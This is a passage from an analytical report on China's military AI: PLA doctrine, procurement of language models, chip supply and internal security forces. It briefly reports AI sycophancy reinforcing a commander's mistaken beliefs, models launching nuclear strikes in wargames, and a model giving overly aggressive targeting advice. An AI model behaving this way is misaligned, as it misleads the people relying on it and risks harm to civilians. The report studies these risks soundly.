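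Two American companies that focus on AI, Anduril and Palantir, had the fastest growth in arms revenue in 2025, at 115 and 67 percent, according to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026). Both entered SIPRI's list of the top 100 arms companies for the first time. All eight Chinese companies on the list, by contrast, are state-owned groups. SIPRI includes at most nine Chinese companies because data are scarce, so it could miss a fast-growing private one, but no Chinese newcomer is known to have won military business on that scale.

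The arms makers therefore probably make the PLA want more uncrewed weapons while slowing development of the software that would make them effective. They have less reason to want the PLA to build its own frontier model, unless one of them gets the contract, because the project would compete with their weapons for money and chips. Liang expects the current procurement reforms to increase competition, which would weaken the monopolies and give smaller AI companies a better chance to sell directly to the PLA.

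## What does Chinese military doctrine want AI to do?

PLA officers judge what arms makers offer by their concept of intelligentized warfare, in which AI would help with everything from finding targets to misleading the enemy. The PLA keeps its operational regulations secret, so outsiders know the concept mainly from speeches, budget statements and essays by military academics.

### From mechanized to intelligentized war

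PLA writers divide modern warfare into three stages by an army's main source of advantage. In mechanized war, the advantage comes from the engines and firepower of tanks, ships and aircraft. In informatized war, it comes from information. Satellites, sensors and data links give units a shared picture of the battlefield, and guided weapons hit what the sensors find. In intelligentized war, AI interprets the information and helps the army act on it. Taiwan's air force journal explained in 2020 that the PLA counts intelligentized war as the fifth generation of war because it includes two earlier generations, fought with blades and then gunpowder.

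Each stage depends on the earlier ones. A program that chooses targets is useless without sensors to find them and missiles to hit them, so China's policy is to develop all three stages together.

China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards its informatized form, with intelligent warfare still "on the horizon", and acknowledged that the PLA had not finished mechanizing. In March 2026 a military spokesman named intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending for the first time, according to Global Times. A military expert told the newspaper that the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made important progress with informatization, but had only just begun intelligentization.

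Sheng Fei and two co-authors wrote in the *PLA Daily* in November 2026 that they expect intelligentization to have three phases. In the first, AI improves parts of the existing force without changing its structure. In the second, enough of the force uses AI that the army has to reorganise, with fewer layers of command and partly autonomous weapons. In the third, the force perceives, decides and adapts largely by itself. If the expert in *Global Times* is right, the PLA is still in the first phase.

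### What AI is supposed to change

PLA theorists see modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, commanders and weapons, as Li Shuwu put it in the *PLA Daily* in November. An army can win such a contest by breaking the connections between the enemy's forces. For example, if 20 missile launchers depend on two radars, destroying the radars could disable all 20. Takshashila's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, an Indian overview, explains that the PLA hopes to use AI to find such weak points and recommend strikes on them. The PLA also wants to protect its own system from such attacks. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, also writing in the *PLA Daily*, imagine soldiers, drones and command posts that each interpret the battle and share the results, so that the others can carry on if a command post is hit.

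The PLA also wants to decide faster than its enemy. Its writers use an American model, the OODA loop, in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A force that completes the loop faster can act again before its opponent has responded. A 2021 article in the *PLA Daily* estimated that the loop took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, armed drones in Nagorno-Karabakh could find and strike targets almost at once.

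These figures compare very different operations, so they are only a rough guide. If they are roughly right, most of the time savings came before modern AI. The loop became 432 times shorter between 1991 and 2003, mainly because of better sensors, communications and guided weapons. AI can save only the minutes that remain, which matter a lot when striking a missile launcher that is about to move but very little when deciding whether to go to war.

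The third idea is that people and machines should work as a team. Zhang and Meng would have machines do the quantitative work, such as sorting signals, estimating probabilities and drafting plans, while people make strategic judgments and weigh values. Kong Rui and colleagues went further in the *PLA Daily* in August 2026, describing "military agents" that can identify targets and plan their own actions, often in large groups, and can operate in places too dangerous for people.

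Finally, PLA writers want to use AI in what they call the cognitive domain, meaning what enemy soldiers, commanders and civilians perceive and believe. An army might use fake videos to weaken the public's will to fight, or feed false data to a commander's sensors. This is the hardest of the four ideas to test, because an army can count destroyed radars more easily than it can measure changes in what people believe.

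### How a strike decision would change

Suppose an enemy has a truck-mounted air-defence radar that moves to a new site every, say, 20 minutes. According to a 2021 *PLA Daily* article on precision strikes, an army has to find and identify a target, track it, strike it and assess the damage.

Under the older, informatized concept, a drone photographs the truck while a listening station detects the radar's signal. The two reports go up separate chains, and an analyst needs ten minutes to work out that they describe the same object. Staff officers spend another ten minutes preparing options. The commander chooses one in five minutes, relying mostly on experience, and the order takes five more to reach a missile unit. By then 30 minutes have passed and the truck has left.

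Under the newer concept, software matches the photograph to the signal within seconds and estimates a 95 percent probability that the truck carries the radar. It keeps tracking the truck, checks which weapons are in range and ranks three options by chance of success and cost. Zhang and Meng advise commanders to accept a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best one, which keeps changing. The commander approves an option after two minutes. A drone hits the truck three minutes later, photographs the damage and sends the data back to improve the software.

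The commander's two minutes are now the slowest part of the decision, which creates pressure to remove them. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the PLA could do this by replacing central control with rules that people set in advance. For example, a commander could let drones attack any radar of a given type within a certain area if the software reports at least 95 percent confidence in the identification and no civilian building is nearby. The drones would refer other cases to a person. The commander would still decide, but hours earlier and without seeing the target. If the drones attacked 40 objects at exactly 95 percent confidence, and the software's estimates were accurate, about two would not be radars.

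Such rules might also solve a problem specific to the PLA, which is that a unit's Party committee can't meet before every strike. The committee could approve the rules beforehand instead. Whoever wrote them would then have much of the power that commanders have now.

### What Xi and his officers asked for in 2026

Xi gave his most direct recent instructions on military AI at a Politburo study session on 30 July. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that he told the PLA to make more use of uncrewed intelligent technologies, develop its information networks further and "gradually build an intelligent military system". Xi also said combat capability was still the test of modernisation, and asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions. These instructions are about weapons, networks and training, and none would require the PLA to have its own frontier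 model.

In August, military academics gave more detail in *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, summarising a Bloomberg report, describes an essay by Major General Zhu, who heads a PLA engineering university. Zhu wants the army to collect huge amounts of battlefield data, use algorithms to design the best plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time. He also expects cognitive warfare to become the core of advanced combat power. In another essay, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed a more modest role for AI, helping commanders process information and make plans.

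Other writers worry that officers will not change their habits. A *PLA Daily* essay of 24 October opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. Earlier that month, another article in the newspaper warned that a technical lead does not automatically become combat power, because muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through new organisation, tactics and command. In November, Zhang Xicheng complained in the same newspaper that some units had received new equipment but still planned operations in the old way. Zhang wrote that even advanced machines are just ornaments without shared data and trained people.

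### The essay on artificial general intelligence

All these writers discuss AI that does particular military jobs. On 21 January 2025 the *PLA Daily* published a full-page essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a human across most tasks. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

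In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Rong and Hu argue that AI does more than improve existing weapons. They think AGI would be far more disruptive, partly because of its speed and breadth of knowledge but mostly because it would accelerate scientific and technological progress.

Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI could end war. Better predictions might prevent wars that start from miscalculation, but AGI would also create new uncertainty because it is opaque and armies have no experience with it. It could make leaders overconfident. It could also favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, which would make war more likely.

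Rong and Hu also doubt that AGI could serve as an ultimate deterrent, as nuclear weapons do. Opponents would have less to fear from a country that did not let AGI fire weapons, but letting it do so would mean that machines decided who lived and died. They cite American research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks in wargames, and they question whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves. They conclude that AI must remain under human control and in line with human values, and that China should embrace AGI while guarding against a surprise attack by an adversary that uses it.

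The essay's translator notes that it has had no visible follow-up, and that later PLA writing turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek. The essay is therefore good evidence that senior military academics had thought about human-level AI by early 2025, but weak evidence that the PLA plans to build or use such AI.

### A route to dominance or better weapons?

PLA writings contain most of the ideas needed to argue for a bid for dominance. Rong and Hu think AGI would speed up science, so the first country to have it might extend its lead in many fields at once. Sheng and colleagues expect a long war between intelligentized forces to make the strong stronger and the weak weaker, because the side that learns faster keeps improving. Zhang Xicheng writes that whoever gets a place in the new military technologies can "define the future", while latecomers will find it very hard to catch up.

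But none of these writers combines the ideas into a plan for lasting power over other states. Sheng and colleagues discuss what happens during a war, and Zhang's new technologies also include quantum information. Zhang is trying to motivate officers, and so has good reason to exaggerate the stakes.

Most of the other writing is about improving the army or catching up with the United States. Zhu argues that China can gain large strategic benefits from fairly small investments by developing unique deterrents. This argument seems to fit a country looking for cheap ways to offset a stronger opponent better than one that expects to dominate everyone. Chai and Hsieh, two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, wrote in 2024 that intelligentization gives China a chance to close the military gap with the United States, or even to find methods that change the rules of war. But they did not expect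 China to overcome its disadvantage in military AI soon.

Some Chinese scholars outside the army expect even less of AI. Jia and Wang, who teach international relations in Beijing, argued in 2020 that AI is essentially a tool for processing data according to clear rules. They expected it to make informatized forces more effective and strengthen conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear deterrence. If so, even a large lead in AI would not let one great power dominate another. But they wrote before the current generation of language models, and AI that accelerated research in the way Rong and Hu imagine would not fit their description.

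The most common view in these texts is that AI will give China better weapons and faster commands, and that falling behind would be dangerous. That fear could still lead China to seek a dominant position. A 2020 article in the *PLA Daily* described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which no great power dares to let its rivals get ahead, even though the systems may be unreliable. China might therefore pursue a decisive lead mainly to stop the United States from getting one, and then have to decide what to do with it.

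### Does the commander keep the last word?

PLA writers usually insist that a human commander must make the final decision. Kong and colleagues give several reasons: autonomous systems are less predictable, nobody has settled who is responsible when one kills, and officers who rely on machines may lose the skills they need when the machines fail.

A *PLA Daily* article in June 2026 gave another reason, which is that AI tends to flatter its user. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports the article's argument that models can learn from human feedback to agree with people who are wrong. For example, a commander who expects a landing in the north might ask a model to assess the reports. If the model emphasised reports that supported this expectation and played down the rest, the commander would become more confident without learning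 anything. Leaving the final decision to the commander would not solve this problem, because the model would already have influenced the commander's judgment.

*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) provides the best measure of how often the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, defends human command. Jaehwan Lim (not the Singaporean major who wrote about political commissars) collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, and counted an article as defending human authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander.

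| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| All coverage of AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |

The claims of human authority therefore grew faster than AI coverage as a whole, rising from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent of it. But Lim also found that articles connecting AI with command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase could have come from the newspaper writing more about AI in command, and only a small part from its insisting more on the human role.

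The phrase "final authority" can also mean different things. Lim found that, in the newspaper's account, commanders may delegate limited autonomy to machines if they keep the ability to intervene. Sheng and colleagues expect people to move from approving each action to supervising the system, and perhaps eventually out of the loop. They still call the human the "final arbiter" because people would write the rules. An article could therefore be among Lim's 153 and still accept that a drone may fire without human approval.

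### Did distrust cause both the purges and the turn to AI?

Lim argues that Xi's purges and the PLA's turn to AI both happened because Xi does not fully trust his commanders to fight well. In Lim's view, Xi removed the people he distrusted and hopes that AI will make up for their loss. Lim thinks this may be why Xi seems to tolerate a Central Military Commission with almost no generals.

Some PLA writing fits this argument well. Zhang and Meng want to put the lessons of past wars and exercises into databases, so that the art of command no longer depends on a few gifted officers. An October 2026 article in the *PLA Daily* calls for turning maxims such as "concentrate superior forces" into mathematical models that computers can use. A leader who has lost his experienced generals would like to have their knowledge stored in a computer. But the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it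 has little recent combat experience of its own to record.

The timing fits much less well, because the PLA was already preparing for intelligentized war in 2019, four years before the current round of purges began. Xi kept promoting his own choices to general after that, so he presumably still trusted many of them while the army was turning to AI. There are also simpler explanations for that turn. Sheng and colleagues attribute it to better technology, competition with other countries and the need to handle more data than people can process.

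AI probably also couldn't replace the men Xi removed. A program that ranks strike options does not choose officers, settle disputes between services or warn Xi that a war would go badly. A model that tends to agree with its user would be especially poor at giving that warning. The PLA also needs trustworthy officers to buy AI systems, test them and supply them with accurate data.

Lim's argument explains what Xi might do with AI now more convincingly than it explains why the PLA originally wanted it. If Xi wants machines to compensate for his commanders, he should prefer systems that apply the centre's rules and report back to it, even if PLA units operate them. Evidence of this would include rules for autonomous weapons that the CMC wrote and theatre commanders could not change, or software that checked commanders' decisions and sent the results to Beijing. Xi's July instructions do not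 mention either.

### Reading an official newspaper

The *PLA Daily* belongs to the CMC and prints nothing without institutional approval. Lim therefore treats its articles as evidence of the army's public commitments, not of officers' private beliefs. The army is less firmly committed to the positions in the essays on military theory, which are often by academics exploring an idea. The editors can print both a call for more autonomy and a warning against it when the CMC has not chosen between them.

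The newspaper's articles also have purposes other than describing policy. A promise that machines will not replace commanders may reassure officers who worry about their jobs. Foreign governments read it too, and China makes similar statements about human control in its diplomacy. A warning that units use new equipment in old ways is probably more informative because the army gains little from admitting it, though such criticism is also a standard way to encourage reform.

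Lim's keyword counts also can't distinguish an author's central argument from a phrase added to satisfy an editor. Purchases, exercises and published rules would be better evidence of what the PLA intends to do with AI, especially on subjects the newspaper has stopped covering. The lack of a sequel to Rong and Hu's essay could mean that the PLA lost interest in AGI, or that it decided the subject was too important to discuss in public.

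## What AI has the army bought, and how well does it work?

The PLA's purchases are a better guide to its plans for AI than its newspaper, because a unit that wants a product has to describe it and find money for it. In 2023 and 2024, military units asked for AI to do a wide range of tasks, from tracking submarines to faking videos. Outsiders know much less about what suppliers delivered, and very little about how well it works. The most capable models in the purchasing records come from civilian companies.

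### Nine thousand requests

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers found the requests using keyword searches and a language model, much as CSET's study of contract awards did, and also used the model to translate them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese text.

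They used the same broad definition of AI, and some of the requests don't mention AI at all. For example, they included projects to measure ocean temperatures because AI could use the data to help find submarines. The figure of 9,000 therefore overstates how often the army asked for AI itself.

The study concentrates on command, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots, chips and training systems for later work. It doesn't count the requests of each kind, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The main kinds were:

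- **Decision support:** software that gathers news, social media and business data, predicts unrest or political tension, and helps commanders allocate forces.
- **Sensing:** programs that clean up weak signals and combine data from radar, sonar, cameras and satellites.
- **Targeting:** programs that find, identify and track objects on land, at sea and in orbit. A few would also assess the damage after a strike.
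- **Cyber operations and communications:** tools to detect intruders, jam satellite signals and keep groups of drones connected.
- **Influence operations:** tools to make and detect deepfakes, map social networks and work out what might sway particular people.

The PLA's requests mentioned ships, submarines and satellites so often that Probasco and colleagues think it wants AI to offset American strengths at sea and in space. Some of the space requests may be less aggressive than they look, because the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects.

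One unit wanted a library of fake media. The software would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and let an operator search them by description. It would then put a face from the library onto a person in another video, or generate a new scene with a synthetic voice. For example, an operator could use stored parts to assemble a video of a foreign general announcing a surrender.

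Another unit asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. CETC had flown 119 drones together in 2017, but the distance is harder to achieve. The Earth's curvature blocks direct radio contact with a low-flying drone that far away, so the system would need relay aircraft or satellites, and an enemy could jam those links.

A third request was for AI to test the strength of encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used as a standard from 2003 to 2013. Such tests could help the PLA protect its own networks, but Probasco and colleagues suspect it also wants to read encrypted messages, perhaps including old ones it has stored.

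### Small budgets and short deadlines

Most requests had small budgets, and none was for a major weapon system. Suppliers often had only three to six months to finish the work. Six months is enough to connect an existing model to a unit's documents, but very little time to develop and field-test a reliable targeting system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the army is trying many ideas and expects some to fail. Many units required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest AI companies.

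The army bought AI on a smaller scale in 2020. *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study, analysed 343 contracts for AI equipment from that year. About 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts between April and November involved AI or autonomy. The main uses were intelligence analysis, forecasting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles.

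That is at most 43 contracts a month. CSET later collected 2,857 awards from 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month. The army has probably increased its purchases, but the later collection also includes services, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

CSET estimated that the PLA as a whole was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI in 2020. The published prices of the later awards add up to $535.5 million over two years. The apparent drop probably reflects how much spending the public notices leave out.

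### From a request to a working system

A request shows that a unit wanted something, but not that anyone supplied it, that it passed its tests or that soldiers use it. The army published more than three times as many requests as awards in 2023 and 2024, which is a good reason not to treat each request as a new capability. These figures don't give a failure rate, because a unit may publish several documents about one purchase and the army doesn't publish every award.

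The public evidence of delivery is thin, and parades like the one in September 2025 reveal little about software.

The evidence is somewhat better for software that analyses public information. Recorded Future (2025), an American intelligence company, found a Chinese defence contractor that claimed to have supplied the PLA with such a tool, built on DeepSeek. The contractor has a commercial reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because general-purpose models are good at translating and summarising text.

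The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some military pilot projects were under way by October 2025. It also quotes a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, an important designer of fighter jets, who said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. He was describing actual use, but for office work rather than combat.

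Command systems seem to be at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the military was still looking for servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and Qwen, according to IANS. The report IANS describes, by two House committees, identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. However, the House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in autumn 2026. DeepSeek's models can evidently help with real attacks, whether or not the PLA uses them that way.

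Tenders for maintenance, upgrades or extra licences would be much stronger evidence of adoption, because an army has no reason to maintain software it never received. Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure adoption, and there is no known public count of such tenders.

### What the army wants language models for

Once a unit has an open-weight model on its own closed network, it can use the model for secret work. When an officer asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the unit's files and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer.

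Military buyers clearly favoured DeepSeek in 2025. Reuters saw about a dozen tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Military buyers have since named more developers.

| Date | What the unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network | GLM |
| March 2025 | A network for cyber training | DeepSeek and others |
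| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents for a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

*Examples from McFaul and Bresnick and IANS.*

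Much of this is office work, which language models already do well in civilian life. Other requests are closer to combat. McFaul and Bresnick found one for a DeepSeek system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles and another for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

The cyber training request came from a unit in Anhui province and specified "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A July 2026 request for a similar facility used the same two phrases, according to IANS. A second unit may have copied the specification, or the Anhui unit may have repeated its request because it did not get what it wanted.

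The military researchers who trained their own systems on the outputs of American models used distillation. They asked a powerful model many questions, collected its answers and trained a smaller model to imitate them. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) explains that the resulting models can run locally without the computing power of a frontier laboratory. But a small model tends to be reliable only on the kinds of question it was trained on, and it can reproduce the larger model's mistakes.

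PLA researchers also make some very optimistic claims about DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation cites one paper in which they describe it as about an eighth of the size of GPT-4 and small enough for platforms such as drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so that comparison is based on a guess. DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At one byte each, they would take up 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than a small drone's computer has, so only a much smaller version would fit.

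Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy are more cautious. They consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and warn that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gives unstable or overly aggressive advice on targets. They also reportedly describe V3 as more compact, although it has as many parameters as R1, so some of this technical work may not be very careful.

### What Chinese military authors complain about

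*China’s Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) analysed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. They were writing for Chinese colleagues, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners. But they may not have known about secret projects, and criticising the army openly can damage a career in China.

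A lack of usable data was a common complaint. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy said that some units still kept records on paper and seldom digitised them. Others worried that China has no recent combat data, and that its exercises are too small and too undemanding to make up for this. A program trained to recognise ships in a calm exercise might fail when an enemy used decoys and smoke.

The writers also doubted that military networks could carry enough information. Drones produce more video than many links can transmit in real time, jamming can cut those links, and long-range communication with underwater vehicles is difficult or impossible. Several of the writers considered Chinese sensors inferior to the best foreign ones.

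Testing was another weak point. The authors noted that the PLA lacked common standards for AI weapons and that nobody could test such a weapon in every situation it might face. Many of them also distrusted AI because they could not explain or predict its decisions. They feared it might hit civilians or friendly forces, or make a crisis worse.

The most outdated complaint is that AI itself is too weak. Current language models routinely handle abstract concepts, which some authors thought AI could not do. These models also come already trained, so a unit no longer needs a large set of labelled examples to translate or summarise documents. Running them locally reduces the need to send data to a distant centre.

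Combat data is still scarce. Many of the requests from 2023 and 2024 were for measurements of underwater noise, salinity and temperature, which could help AI detect a submarine in peacetime but cannot show how an American submarine crew would behave in a war. Since April 2024, one headquarters, the new Information Support Force, has been responsible for the networks, but there is little public evidence that they now carry more data or resist jamming better.

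There is also little sign that testing has improved. According to the Jamestown Foundation, defence institutes' evaluations of DeepSeek found unpredictable delays, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and samples too small to support firm conclusions. Language models have also added reasons for distrust. Recorded Future thinks the PLA worries that foreign agencies could use AI to plant convincing false material in the public sources its analysts read. A tool that summarises thousands of articles a day could quickly pass this material on to commanders.

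### How far does the army depend on American chips?

Military buyers have kept asking for Nvidia's chips despite American export controls. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for the A100 or A800.

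The controls have made buying harder. WireScreen, the data company that published Costello's report, found failed tenders and suppliers who ran short. Buyers relied more on intermediaries, shell companies and rented computing power. Some servers sold as "domestic" contained American chips, so a requirement for Chinese equipment doesn't guarantee that a unit received it.

Units want these chips for research as well as for running models. The laboratory that asked for 16 Nvidia H100s in May 2025 wanted to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which affect how objects appear on sensors. In July 2024 another unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips, according to McFaul and Bresnick. That would keep 10,000 processor cores running for about six weeks.

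In reply to Costello's findings, an Nvidia spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than appear in the records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That threshold is too high, because DeepSeek reported training V3 on only 2,048 Nvidia chips. The laboratory's 16 chips are far fewer than either figure, but they are plenty for running a mid-sized model or adapting it to a military task. The public records contain little information about how many chips the army has in total, and McFaul and Bresnick do not estimate the number.

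The army can use Chinese chips as an alternative for running finished models. Many of its procurement notices require domestic technology, and Reuters found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei's chips, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The Jamestown Foundation describes a private company, 100 Trust, that sells servers built mainly around Huawei's processors and has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan.

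The PLA therefore depends on American technology more for research and training than for everyday use. Some of this dependence is indirect, because DeepSeek trained its models on American chips. The "DeepSeek-70B" that the laboratory wanted to run on its H100s was probably a version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek had retrained. New export controls could slow the next generation of Chinese models, but the army could keep using the copies it already has.

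### Behind the private laboratories

The PLA is almost certainly behind China's private laboratories in general-purpose AI. Its units ask for civilian models by name, even for cyber training and command systems, where a military model would be most useful. They would have less reason to do so if the army had better models of its own.

The civilian models have also become very strong in areas the army cares about. In September 2026 an American developer rated Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building cyber exploits as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. No public evidence suggests that the PLA has trained anything comparable.

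The army can download such a model on the day of its release, but putting it to use takes longer. The Anhui unit asked for DeepSeek within about two months of the company becoming famous. It then had to choose a supplier, install the system on a closed network and test it. If these steps take six months, and Chinese laboratories release new models every few months, many units will be using a version that the developer has already replaced.

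The PLA may match or lead private companies in some specialised AI, such as programs that identify submarines from sonar recordings. Private laboratories lack the data to build such programs and have few customers for them. But outsiders cannot test the PLA's programs, and a lead in sonar analysis would not give the army a better general-purpose model.

A secret military model could change this assessment, because the units that publish tenders might not know about it. But the model would require chips and engineers that companies also want, and it would be hard to keep those companies from noticing that they were missing.

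## Do the internal security forces hold a rival source of AI power?

Three other forces help the PLA keep the Communist Party in power: the police under the MPS, the intelligence officers of the MSS, and the People's Armed Police (PAP), a paramilitary force that deals with riots and terrorism and guards important sites. The two ministries probably know far more than the PLA about people inside China. But none of the three is known to have its own frontier model, and the PAP, the most heavily armed of them, takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, as the PLA does.

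### Two chains of command

The MPS and the MSS are civilian ministries under the State Council, and the Party supervises them through its political and legal affairs commission. Most police officers work for local bureaus, which local leaders still firmly control (Wuthnow 2022, *Who Commands the Gun?*). The MSS publishes much less about its organisation than the MPS does.

The PAP has more than 500,000 personnel. Until 2018 the State Council and the CMC shared command of it, and local officials could deploy it themselves. Under rules from 1997, for example, a city government could apparently deploy a squadron of fewer than 100 people. Some officials used the force to collect taxes or seize land. Bo Xilai, the Party chief of Chongqing and a rival of Xi, sent armed police after his former police chief, who had fled to an American consulate. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's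 *Why China’s armed police will now only take orders from Xi* warned that local factions could use the PAP against the central leadership.

Since 1 January 2018 the PAP has answered only to the CMC, under a Party decision reported in Xinhua's *Armed police to be commanded by CPC Central Committee, CMC* (2017). Local leaders must now request its help. In wartime it can take orders from a theatre command, so it could work directly for the army. In *China's Other Army* (2019), Wuthnow suggests that it might one day help pacify Taiwan.

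The change made it harder for a provincial politician to use the PAP against Xi, but it put the PAP, the country's largest paramilitary force, in the same hierarchy as the generals. The CMC can still use the PAP against a disloyal army unit. But if members of the CMC were disloyal, the PAP would be a less independent counterweight than a force under civilian command.

### Does China spend more on police than on soldiers?

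The Chinese Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) sets central defence spending for 2026 at 1.91 trillion yuan, up 7 percent, and central public security spending at 258 billion yuan, up 5.9 percent. The defence figure is more than seven times as large, but the public security figure leaves out most police spending, which local governments pay for. In 2022 local governments paid 86 percent of all domestic security spending, which totalled 1.44 trillion yuan, almost the same as that year's defence budget of 1.45 trillion.

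The total for 2026 is unknown because the finance ministry doesn't publish national spending targets by category, according to MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026). This hardly affects the defence figure, since including local spending raises the 2026 defence budget only to 1.94 trillion yuan, according to CCTV+'s *China-Defense Spending Arrangement* (2026).

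The PAP complicates the comparison further because the CMC commands it, but China counts its budget as public security, not defence. Its central budget was 178.8 billion yuan in 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* That is nearly three-quarters of the central government's public security spending. Counting the PAP's 146 billion yuan as defence in 2022 would give about 1.6 trillion yuan for forces under the CMC and 1.3 trillion for the rest of public security.

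Both totals are also incomplete. The domestic security figures leave out the MSS, whose budget is secret, and the US Department of Defense estimated in 2025 that real military spending was 32 to 63 percent above the official budget. At the local level, the Xinjiang Public Security Department withholds its functions and structure from its published accounts for 2025 (*2025年度部门决算公开说明*), which list receipts of about 1.58 billion yuan.

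The budgets show that the police are a very large organisation, but not how much AI they have. Much of the money pays for people, and the published figures do not separate spending on AI from spending on other equipment.

### What AI do they have?

The police have used big-data analysis since 2012, according to *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025). A typical platform matches number plates, faces, phone records and identity documents to show where someone has been and whom they met. *China's police pledge to build new quality combat capacity with tech* (The Star, 2024) reports that local forces have promised to use such data to predict risks ranging from phone scams to subversion.

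Language models let police search material that older software handled badly, such as officers' written reports and recorded calls. In The New York Times' *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, an iFlytek representative says that police reports are especially valuable to the company because there are so many of them, and that its speech model recognises 202 Chinese dialects. He was promoting his product, but a model that recognised even half of those dialects would let police search conversations that few officers in Beijing could follow.

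Everyday police use of AI is less impressive. The Jamestown Foundation found that police were testing DeepSeek for analysing faces, vehicles and crowds in real time, but that most projects were still pilots and officers mainly used the model to draft documents. In *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work*, a paper from a police university, Lin (2025) complains of slow responses and inefficient service in digital policing.

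The MSS wants AI for finding and following spies. The New York Times reported in 2023 that MSS officers had asked for a program that would instantly create dossiers on people of interest in Beijing's embassy district. The program would combine data from cameras, number plates, phones and contacts, and look for each person's weaknesses. The newspaper relied on internal documents and interviews with more than two dozen current and former American officials, according to NewsNation's *‘No surprise’ Chinese spies using AI*. The documents are good evidence of what the MSS wanted, but not of how well the finished program works.

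Contractors do some of this work abroad. In 2025 OpenAI found people using its models to create false personas on X and to translate messages meant for a US senator. OpenAI thought they were probably contractors rather than MSS officers, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. Contractors can use a foreign chatbot without the ministry building its own tools, but the foreign company can read their requests and close their accounts.

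The MSS could also steal a frontier model. Former American officials told Congress in July 2026 that they expect China to use many kinds of espionage against American AI companies, according to Defense One (2026). If the MSS stole the weights of an unreleased model, it might hold better AI than either the PLA or China's own companies, at least until it shared them. There is no public evidence that the MSS has stolen such weights.

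Least is known about the PAP. Official media have shown its units training with reconnaissance drones, bomb-disposal robots and robot dogs. An operator can steer all of these by remote control, so the pictures reveal little about the PAP's AI. A drone would need much better software to follow a suspect through a crowd by itself than to film a building.

### Who can see whose data?

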